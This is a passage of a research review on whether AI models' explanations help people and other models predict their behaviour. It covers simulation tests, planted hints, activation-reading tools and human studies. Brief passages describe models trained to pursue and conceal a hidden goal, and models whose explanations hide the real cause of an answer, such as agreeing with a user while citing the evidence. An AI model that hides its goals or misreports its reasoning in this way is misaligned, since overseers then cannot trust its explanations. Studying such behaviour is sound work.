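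A subtler problem is that a prediction can depend on knowledge outside the explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues' instructions for generating counterfactuals, a model reasons that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. A dollar bill weighs about 1 gram, so the expected prediction is yes. But the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. If the model takes a dollar bill to weigh 3 grams, it will answer no, and the explanation will lose credit even though it described the model's reasoning accurately.

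Chen and colleagues knew about this problem and decided that readers should fill such gaps with human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes about every object would take too long. That is defensible under the belief standard, since real readers do much the same and a wrong prediction is still a wrong belief. But the error doesn't show that the explanation was at fault. A baseline of predictions made without the explanation helps, because a reader who doesn't know what the model believes about dollar bills will often be wrong either way.

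Mayne and colleagues solve this problem by taking the counterfactuals from real data. They choose records that differ from the original in at most two features and whose correct answers are not all the same. NSG fell steadily as the researchers raised the limit to five features. An NSG of 30% therefore applies only to cases within the chosen limit, and the explanations may be much less useful for cases that differ more.

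This method needs a table of records with comparable features, which most conversations don't provide. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI investigator to look for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and edit the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

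Karvonen and colleagues filter out edits that change several things at once, whereas Mayne and colleagues deliberately include them. Changing one thing makes it clearer what caused the behaviour, so it is better for checking a claim such as "the parameter names misled the model". Changing several things is closer to what a doctor faces, because one patient rarely differs from the next in only one respect.

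Hong and Roth compared several kinds of counterfactual question while keeping the explanations the same. They made some of the questions by adding background facts to the original. Without an explanation, a weaker AI reader answered 40.5% of these correctly and a stronger one 62.7%, so the stronger reader had less room to improve. The weaker reader scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because readers could decline to guess. If so, an explanation could raise accuracy just by making the reader more willing to answer. No kind of question gave the largest gain in every setting.

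### Models that answer inconsistently

If a model diagnoses heart disease in the same patient in seven runs out of ten, a reader who knows this and always predicts heart disease will still be wrong 30% of the time. An explanation can't prevent these errors, so the model's inconsistency limits how high the explanation can score.

Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two models by running them repeatedly on every counterfactual and calculating the score of an imaginary reader who always predicts the model's most common answer. The highest possible NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. Given how well the readers did without explanations, these limits correspond to accuracies of about 94% and 97%.

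The two models' actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. Qwen's explanations came closer to the best achievable score than Gemma's did, although the two sets would look equally good without the ceilings.

A fairer test would ask the reader how often the model will give each answer, and compare these predictions with the results of many runs. Unlike the ordinary test, it could reward a model for accurately describing its choice as arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues partly do this by collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, count it as having no effect if the frequency moved by at most 15, and leave out the cases in between.

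### Comparison with planted hints

A popular alternative is to plant a hint in the prompt. Researchers might give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint evidently influenced it, so the researchers check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

This test is useful because the researchers know something that a faithful explanation should include. They can look for a specific kind of concealment, such as a model agreeing with the user but attributing its answer to the evidence, without needing a reader to make predictions. The test can also be seen as a simulation test with a single counterfactual, the same question without the hint.

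Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests suffer from a "vanishing signal problem". An explanation counts only if the hint changed the answer, and newer models increasingly ignore hints. Suppose an old model follows the hint on 300 questions out of 1,000 and a new one on only 5. Researchers can estimate fairly well how often the old model's explanations mention relying on the hint, but five cases are too few for a good estimate of the new model's rate. A model that never follows a hint gets no score, even though its explanations of other answers may still be unfaithful. By contrast, a simulation test will always have something to measure, because even a perfect diagnostic model should change its answer when a relevant symptom changes.

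I think simulation tests could still become less reliable as readers improve. Readers may predict the model so well without an explanation that an explanation can add little, which would make NSG noisy. Testers can choose harder counterfactuals, but they would then have to be careful when comparing new scores with old ones.

Hint tests are also narrow, since they involve one planted cause and one expected effect. Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts (2026), in which a method for making explanations more faithful improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. A good result on hint tests may therefore be weak evidence that explanations of other behaviour are faithful.

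### Beliefs about internal state

All of these tests rely on running the model to find out what the right answer is. If a reader comes to believe that a model suspects it is being tested or is planning a rhyme, we can't tell from its output whether that belief is true.

Researchers can sometimes test a belief about a model by changing its internal state and checking whether its behaviour changes as the belief implies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity associated with Texas. When they replaced it with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step. Such experiments take a lot of effort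 for each prompt, so researchers often use easier substitutes.

One substitute is to plant facts. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make two altered copies of a model, for example one that treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher and one that treats her as a lawyer. In their main experiments, they do this by adding the false fact to the prompt. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, so a good measure of faithfulness should score it higher than "she is a lawyer" for the first copy.

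Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures in this way, including a version of simulatability, and found that all of them often did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against the belief standard, because in their version of simulatability, the reader predicts the answer to the original question. Both explanations lead the reader to predict "no", which is correct for both copies, so the test is unlikely to distinguish the explanations. Having the reader predict the answer to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" should work much better, because only the first copy should answer "yes".

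Another substitute is to *plant an objective*. Researchers train a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then test whether an investigator can discover the goal using an explanation method. Because the researchers chose the goal, they can check the investigator's answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the results can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model, and that success may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and otherwise have natural-looking outputs and activations. If training leaves obvious traces, an investigator may find the goal much more easily than in an ordinary model.

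When researchers can't plant the right answer, they can check whether a measure changes in the expected direction, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the descriptions of Claude's suspicion that it was being tested. Failing this check would have been strong evidence against the descriptions, but passing it doesn't establish exactly what they detect. The check also applies to averages over many prompts, so it can't establish whether the model was suspicious in any particular conversation.

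## Do models' explanations help other models predict them?

In most experiments, a language model predicts another model's answers better after reading that model's explanations. The improvement is usually modest, tends to shrink when the predicting model is stronger, and disappears on some kinds of questions.

### How large is the gain?

The broadest evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who ran their simulation test on 18 models, all from 2025. They were six sizes of Qwen 3, four of Gemma 3, three models each from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, and two from Gemini 3. The seven datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff leaving a company, income, responses to a bank's marketing, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals. Every question had two possible answers, so random guessing would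 be right about half the time.

Averaged over the five readers, explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain (NSG) ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Even the most useful explanations therefore left the readers with almost two thirds of their original errors. Some examples:

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
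|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Very small models explained themselves badly, and in the Qwen 3 family NSG rose with every increase in size. Above a fairly low level of capability, though, more capable models did no better. Gemma 3 4B scored highest, although it is far weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. Giving a model more time to reason also made little difference, with NSG rising slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showing no clear trend for GPT-5.2.

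These averages also hide many failures. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations left all five readers with the wrong prediction.

### Stronger readers gain less

The three weaker readers in this experiment improved by 11 to 12 points when they had the explanations. The two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, improved by only about 5. They had less room to improve, since they were already right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations, compared with 65% to 68% for the others. But this doesn't fully account for the difference. Explanations removed about a third of the weaker readers' errors and less than a quarter of the stronger readers' errors. (The stronger readers made far fewer predictions, so the comparison is rough.)

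Both readers predicted too often that the model would change its answer. The weaker reader, Qwen3-32B, made this mistake more often, which partly explains why it benefited more from explanations. When the model kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17% to 12%.

Hong and Roth also found that a stronger reader gained less from explanations. They used yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models that explained their answers were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all older than the models in Mayne and colleagues' test. The weaker reader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, improved by about 30 percentage points on average, and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, improved by about 15.

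The scoring inflates these gains, which look much larger than the ones above, because Hong and Roth counted an answer as wrong when a reader declined to guess. Averaged over all conditions, explanations raised the share of questions the weaker reader answered by about 32 points, but raised its accuracy on those it answered by only about 3 points.

In one condition, for example, GPT-4 explained its answers with a chain of thought and also wrote the follow-up questions. With the explanations, the share of questions the weaker reader answered rose from 57% to 91%, and its overall score rose from 48% to 81%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its score would have risen from about 69% to about 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

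That is still a gain, because the reader's guesses in this condition became more accurate, going from 84% to 88%. If the explanations had only made the reader guess more often, its accuracy should have fallen. The explanations seem to have given it good grounds for predictions it would otherwise have declined to make.

### Does it have to be the model's own explanation?

To find out how much of the gain was specific to the model, Mayne and colleagues used the control described earlier, in which readers get another model's explanation of the same answer. The replacement always came from a model in a different family, and they left out readers from the same family as either model.

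In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time there, while Sonnet's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a counterfactual employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five readers predicted a model's answer correctly when they had that model's own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

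Such a clear reversal isn't typical. The table gives the average NSG for the top models in each family.

| Family explained | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage of own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

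The model's own explanation did better in every family, and each difference was statistically significant but small. Between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained after the swap, and using the model's own explanation added roughly one correct prediction in every 100 or 200.

The remaining benefit may have survived the swap because any sensible argument for the original answer would have made readers less likely to expect a change. Or the other model's reasons may also have been true of the model being predicted. Models learn from much the same text, so they probably associate similar symptoms with heart disease, and one model's explanation could be a good guess at another's reasons. The swap can't distinguish between these possibilities, but adding explanations that defend the same answer with deliberately irrelevant reasons would help.

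Hong and Roth's results are some evidence that explanations do more than encourage readers to expect the same answer again. Seeing GPT-4's explanations usually made the readers less likely to repeat its original answer.

Mayne and colleagues treat the advantage of a model's own explanation as evidence of "privileged self-knowledge", meaning information about its decisions that an outside observer couldn't get from its inputs and outputs. In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could come from the model examining its own reasoning or from facts it learned about itself during training.

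A third possibility requires even less self-knowledge. If a model tends to focus on how long employees have been in their jobs, that tendency will influence both its explanations and its later answers. The explanation would then help to predict the answers even if the model couldn't inspect its own decisions. Reasoning models could also be copying reasons from their chain of thought. Copying can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models had one without producing a separate chain of thought, although theirs was the smallest.

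Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about how one of the two behaves. That model was no better at predicting its own behaviour than the other model was at predicting it. They acknowledge that other researchers found an advantage with the same two models in a narrower test with planted hints.

The belief standard doesn't require self-knowledge, but the source of an explanation matters to an overseer. If another model's explanation is nearly as useful as the model's own, most of what the reader learns is probably how models in general would approach the question. An overseer most needs to know how this model differs from others, and the swap test suggests that explanations convey only a little of that.

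### Which kinds of explanation help?

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether a chain of thought helps more than an explanation written for the user. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for the user were consistently more helpful. They suggest that the chains of thought, which are much longer, may bury the relevant information. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the two were about equally useful.

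A later comparison strongly favoured the chain of thought. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open-weight models from 2024 answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions had no answer in the passage, so the models could abstain. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly, apart from minor formatting differences.

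The researchers compared the models' own explanations with *verbalized feature attributions*, lists of important input features turned into ordinary sentences. A procedure called MExGen alters parts of the passage, measures how much the model's output changes, and ranks the parts by their influence. They inserted the highest-ranked part into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the evidence as a more fluent sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

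| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Evidence rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A single word was useless, presumably because it didn't show the reader why it mattered. The rewritten evidence read better than the clumsy template with a whole sentence, but was much less useful. Polishing the explanation made it more plausible but worse by the belief standard, because it informed the reader less well.

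Some of the chain of thought's success may come from leakage. One passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, the model abstained. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would give a date. With the chain of thought, which included the remark that the passage didn't mention that office, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would abstain. But the remark practically answers the question, so GPT-5 mini didn't need to learn much about the model. This kind of leakage is a risk whenever both questions are about the same passage.

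Hong and Roth also tested whether one model's chain of thought helps to predict another model. Llama's chain of thought improved GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama by 24.0 points, and its predictions of Mistral and Qwen by an average of 18.2. Hong and Roth conclude that the reasoning contains mostly information about the task, plus some that is specific to the model. The model-specific part may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Mistral's and Qwen's own chains of thought added an average of 20.3 points, only about 2 more than Llama's did. That gap is similar to the small advantage in Mayne and colleagues' swap test.

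### Which questions do explanations help with?

Mayne and colleagues' results varied more between datasets than between most of the models. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models made the readers' predictions worse. NSG for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%. A smaller test on questions about social stereotypes also gave low scores of 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

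The datasets differ in so many ways that Mayne and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from this. One possible reason for the difference is that a diagnosis depends on a few recorded features, and an explanation can identify which of them mattered. An explanation of a moral choice more often cites a general principle. A reader will expect the model to apply that principle to the next dilemma, but it may not.

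An older experiment on similar subject matter found no benefit. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, including moral dilemmas, harmful requests and power seeking. It avoided questions with objectively correct answers, because a reader who knows the right answer can often predict a competent model without understanding it. The two models tested were small even for 2023, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

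The reader, GPT-4, saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and had to predict the probability that the model would say yes to a new question. In the test conditions, it also saw an explanation of each answer. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation. One was the model's own step-by-step rationale, and another was a similar question that the model had answered differently. The other two were lists of influential words, one derived from the model's attention patterns and the other from a method called integrated gradients.

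GPT-4's predictions were scored by KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the model's actual ones, where zero is perfect. Without explanations, GPT-4 scored 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it scored 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. Some explanations helped on particular topics, but no kind of explanation helped consistently.

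To test whether GPT-4 was just bad at using explanations, Mills and colleagues replaced the model it was predicting with a simple formula that had five variables. A vague description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least of something this simple. The test was also much easier because GPT-4 started with a far larger error than it had with the real models, so it had more room to improve.

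When the model writes longer text, the usefulness of its explanations again seems to depend on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* tested GPT-4 Turbo on news summaries and medical suggestions. The researchers split each explanation into separate claims and measured precision, the share of what those claims would lead a reader to expect that appeared in the model's response to a new input. For summaries, precision was 81% with a chain of thought and 89% with a post-hoc rationale. For medical suggestions, it was only 51% and 59%.

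The high score for summaries is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the experiment had no baseline to show how much they added. A typical explanation was that a summary should include the key event, which nearly anyone would expect of a news summary anyway. The medical explanations made more specific claims, such as what to do for a nasal discharge that had lasted over three months, so they had more chances to be wrong. Their score is also less reliable, because the automatic procedure divided only 57% of them correctly, compared with 96% for the summaries.

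### Do tools that read activations help?

An explanation of a model's behaviour doesn't have to come from the model's own account of itself. Researchers can also give the reader a tool that interprets the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools on real behaviour that their AI investigator had discovered. They call their method CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

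1. A model responds to tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in various ways to find the cause. For each edit, it collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

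This process produced the earlier example in which Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two parameters. The function, randomNum, multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and then adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it. Gemma evidently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the code.

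Karvonen and colleagues then turned the experiments into claims for a reader to judge. One claim was that renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" would change the frequency of Gemma's mistake by at least 30 percentage points. In one condition, the reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw only the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the others, it could also use one of the tools up to five times.

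An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes activations in English. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks them down into features, each with a short label. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

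| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any reader's score, and two lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either.

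The likely reason is that the tools rarely describe causes. Each claim is that some feature of the prompt affects some behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. The descriptions Opus had requested stated the causal link explicitly for only 3 of them (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every position in the conversation raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could already infer from the conversation.

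Sometimes the descriptions were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The reader had to estimate the probability that changing that default would change Gemma's choice. From the conversation alone, it estimated 56%. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the reader lowered its estimate to 32%. In fact, changing the default stopped Gemma from looking up "xqc".

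In other cases the descriptions did help. Gemma recommended a small model for building a chatbot, although that model can't generate text. Opus at first estimated a 50% chance that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so Opus lowered its estimate to 25%. Gemma kept making the same kind of recommendation.

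Overall, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't.

### Why do the results differ?

Karvonen and colleagues' result is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' because the two concern different kinds of explanation. A model that explains its own answer usually gives a reason, such as an employee's short time in the job, and the reader can apply it to the next case. The activation tools mostly report which concepts are present, so the reader has to work out how those concepts affect the answer. The lists of influential words in ALMANACS have the same weakness, and single words were also useless in the comparison with Wikipedia passages.

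The tools have done better in experiments where researchers trained a model to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the secret then stands out in the activations because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. When a model behaves oddly without such training, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt that the reader can already see.

The tools failed even though there was room for improvement. Opus 4.8 was wrong about more than a quarter of the claims when it had only the conversation. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were wrong slightly less often in Mayne and colleagues' baseline, and explanations still improved their accuracy by about 5 points. However, many of CHIVE's remaining cases may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

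The reader's ability probably matters more, because a capable reader can often guess the right reason without an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues took four puzzling behaviours that other researchers had explained with the help of a natural-language autoencoder, and described them to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. For every behaviour, both models named the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An explanation has to contain something less obvious to be useful to readers like these.

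The models' own rationales in ALMANACS did give reasons, so their failure needs another explanation. The models were small and old, and GPT-4 had already seen ten of their answers to similar questions, so it could learn a good deal without any explanation. The subject matter may also have contributed, since the newer models that Mayne and colleagues tested did poorly on moral dilemmas too. The two experiments therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest.

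None of these experiments shows whether a model's own explanation would help a strong reader predict the behaviours that CHIVE finds. It might not, because many of these behaviours are mistakes, and a model that could detect that it was relying on the names "max" and "min" instead of the arithmetic would probably not have made the mistake.

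## Do human readers come away with correct beliefs?

The readers in those experiments were language models, but developers mostly intend explanations for people. In tests with people, explanations have improved predictions less reliably, and have sometimes made people much more confident but not much more accurate.

### An early test with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they describe as the first experiments to isolate how much explanations help people predict a model's output. They used two small classifiers, one that predicted whether a film review was positive and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

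For predictions about new inputs, the students studied 16 examples of the classifier's behaviour and made their predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Other predictions were about edited inputs, with explanations that concerned the original versions. The classifier was wrong on half of the original examples, so a student couldn't do well just by working out the right answer.

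Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME estimates how much each of a few features counted for or against the prediction. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction will probably stay the same. The decision boundary method lists edits that would reverse the prediction, and the prototype method shows a similar known case. The composite combines all four. The table shows the change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points. Each prediction counts twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

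| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 figures, those for LIME on income records and prototypes on edited inputs, were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 20, so this is weak evidence that anything helped. But the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could have missed real benefits.

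One failure shows that an explanation may not help students predict how the classifier will judge an edited review. The classifier had judged the original review positive, and Anchor's explanation was that it contained the word "bittersweet". The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited version. The classifier judged that version negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions, made with various explanations, were correct.

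The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings were a poor guide to whether the explanation helped, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about ratings. For income records, the composite was among the highest rated, at 5.1, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction. That range includes zero, and even its upper end is small.

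### Predicting GPT-4's answers

Hong and Roth ran their test on 28 student volunteers as well as on models. The students predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions in the same two phases, first without its explanations and then with them. The test used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups that the researchers produced in different ways.

For example, GPT-4's answer was that you couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. Its explanation was that Oscars have a different shape and weight and would probably get damaged. One follow-up question was whether you could do it if someone modified the Oscars to match standard pins. The table shows how often the students' predictions were correct.

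| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Swaps a key term for a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Supposes that a condition is different | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Strengthens or weakens a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
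| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2 |

With so few people, an overall gain of two points could easily be chance. The students' average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, although more than a third of their predictions were still wrong. Some of this rise may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Researchers could measure that effect with a group that answered twice without getting an explanation.

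Hong and Roth also found four patterns in the reasons the students wrote down. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied to the follow-up. One student read that the National School Lunch Program gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred that GPT-4 would think few pupils are guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up was almost the same as the original, students had usually already predicted the same answer, and the explanation just confirmed it.

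The explanation often didn't help readers predict GPT-4's answer when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't discuss. One student read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", saw that the conditions had changed, and couldn't tell what GPT-4 would say.

In the most worrying cases, an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a student took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth classify such explanations as persuasive but "not diagnostic". They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each pattern is.

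### Which sentence mattered?

People also use a chain of thought to work out how a model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in the chain influenced later ones.

The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B solve 15 school arithmetic problems. They then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time, kept the rest, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They always took the model's most probable next word, so random variation couldn't explain any difference. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced the original one. Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers found no mistakes in a sample of 200 judgments they checked by hand.

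Each of the 50 test questions showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Deleting only one of the four would change the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the changed target would begin. The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were:

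- **A:** a remark that James is doing sprints
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** an announcement that the model will start with the components of the problem

The correct answer is C. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find" instead of continuing to list the facts. So C affected what the model did next, not which facts it had. The hint suggested this because it described a different next step rather than a different distance. B looks right because it is the only option that contains the number 60, but the model wrote an equivalent sentence without B, presumably because it could still find the length of a sprint in the original question.

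On average, participants chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

Pooling the answers helped only a little. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions, and that answer was correct on 10 of those questions (40%). (The abstract gives 42%, but the results section gives 40%, and 42% of 25 is not a whole number.) The most popular answer was also correct on 40% of all 50 questions. Pooled judgement therefore beat guessing, but on 15 questions at least half of the participants held the same false belief about the model.

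People answered 37.8% of questions correctly for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% for Qwen's. They did worse than random guessing on Qwen's, which suggests that the text misled them. Each model supplied only about half of the questions, though, so some of the difference between the models may come from the particular sentences.

### What the test leaves open

Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that participants could follow the arithmetic. But the models may be able to solve these problems while writing down almost nothing, and every fact they use is already in the question. On a harder problem, a late step might depend on a result that appears only once, and readers might find that dependence much easier to see. Levy and colleagues expect their main finding to hold in other domains, but they haven't tested this.

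Deleting one sentence at a time also misses the effect of information that appears twice. In one problem, people most often chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Deleting it made no difference, but a later sentence repeated the same fact. People who chose it may have been right that the model used the fact, even though the model didn't need that particular sentence.

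Some of the correct answers may be impossible to work out from the text. After correctly calculating that 16 glasses cost $64, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Wait, is that right?" This depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier. Without them, the model went straight on to state the total. Checking and finishing were probably almost equally likely at that point, so a trivial change could decide which the model did. If many questions are like this, the low scores partly reflect the models' sensitivity to small changes, as well as people's failure to understand the models. Giving the same questions to language models would help show how much of the answer the text contains.

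### Predicting answers while misreading the process

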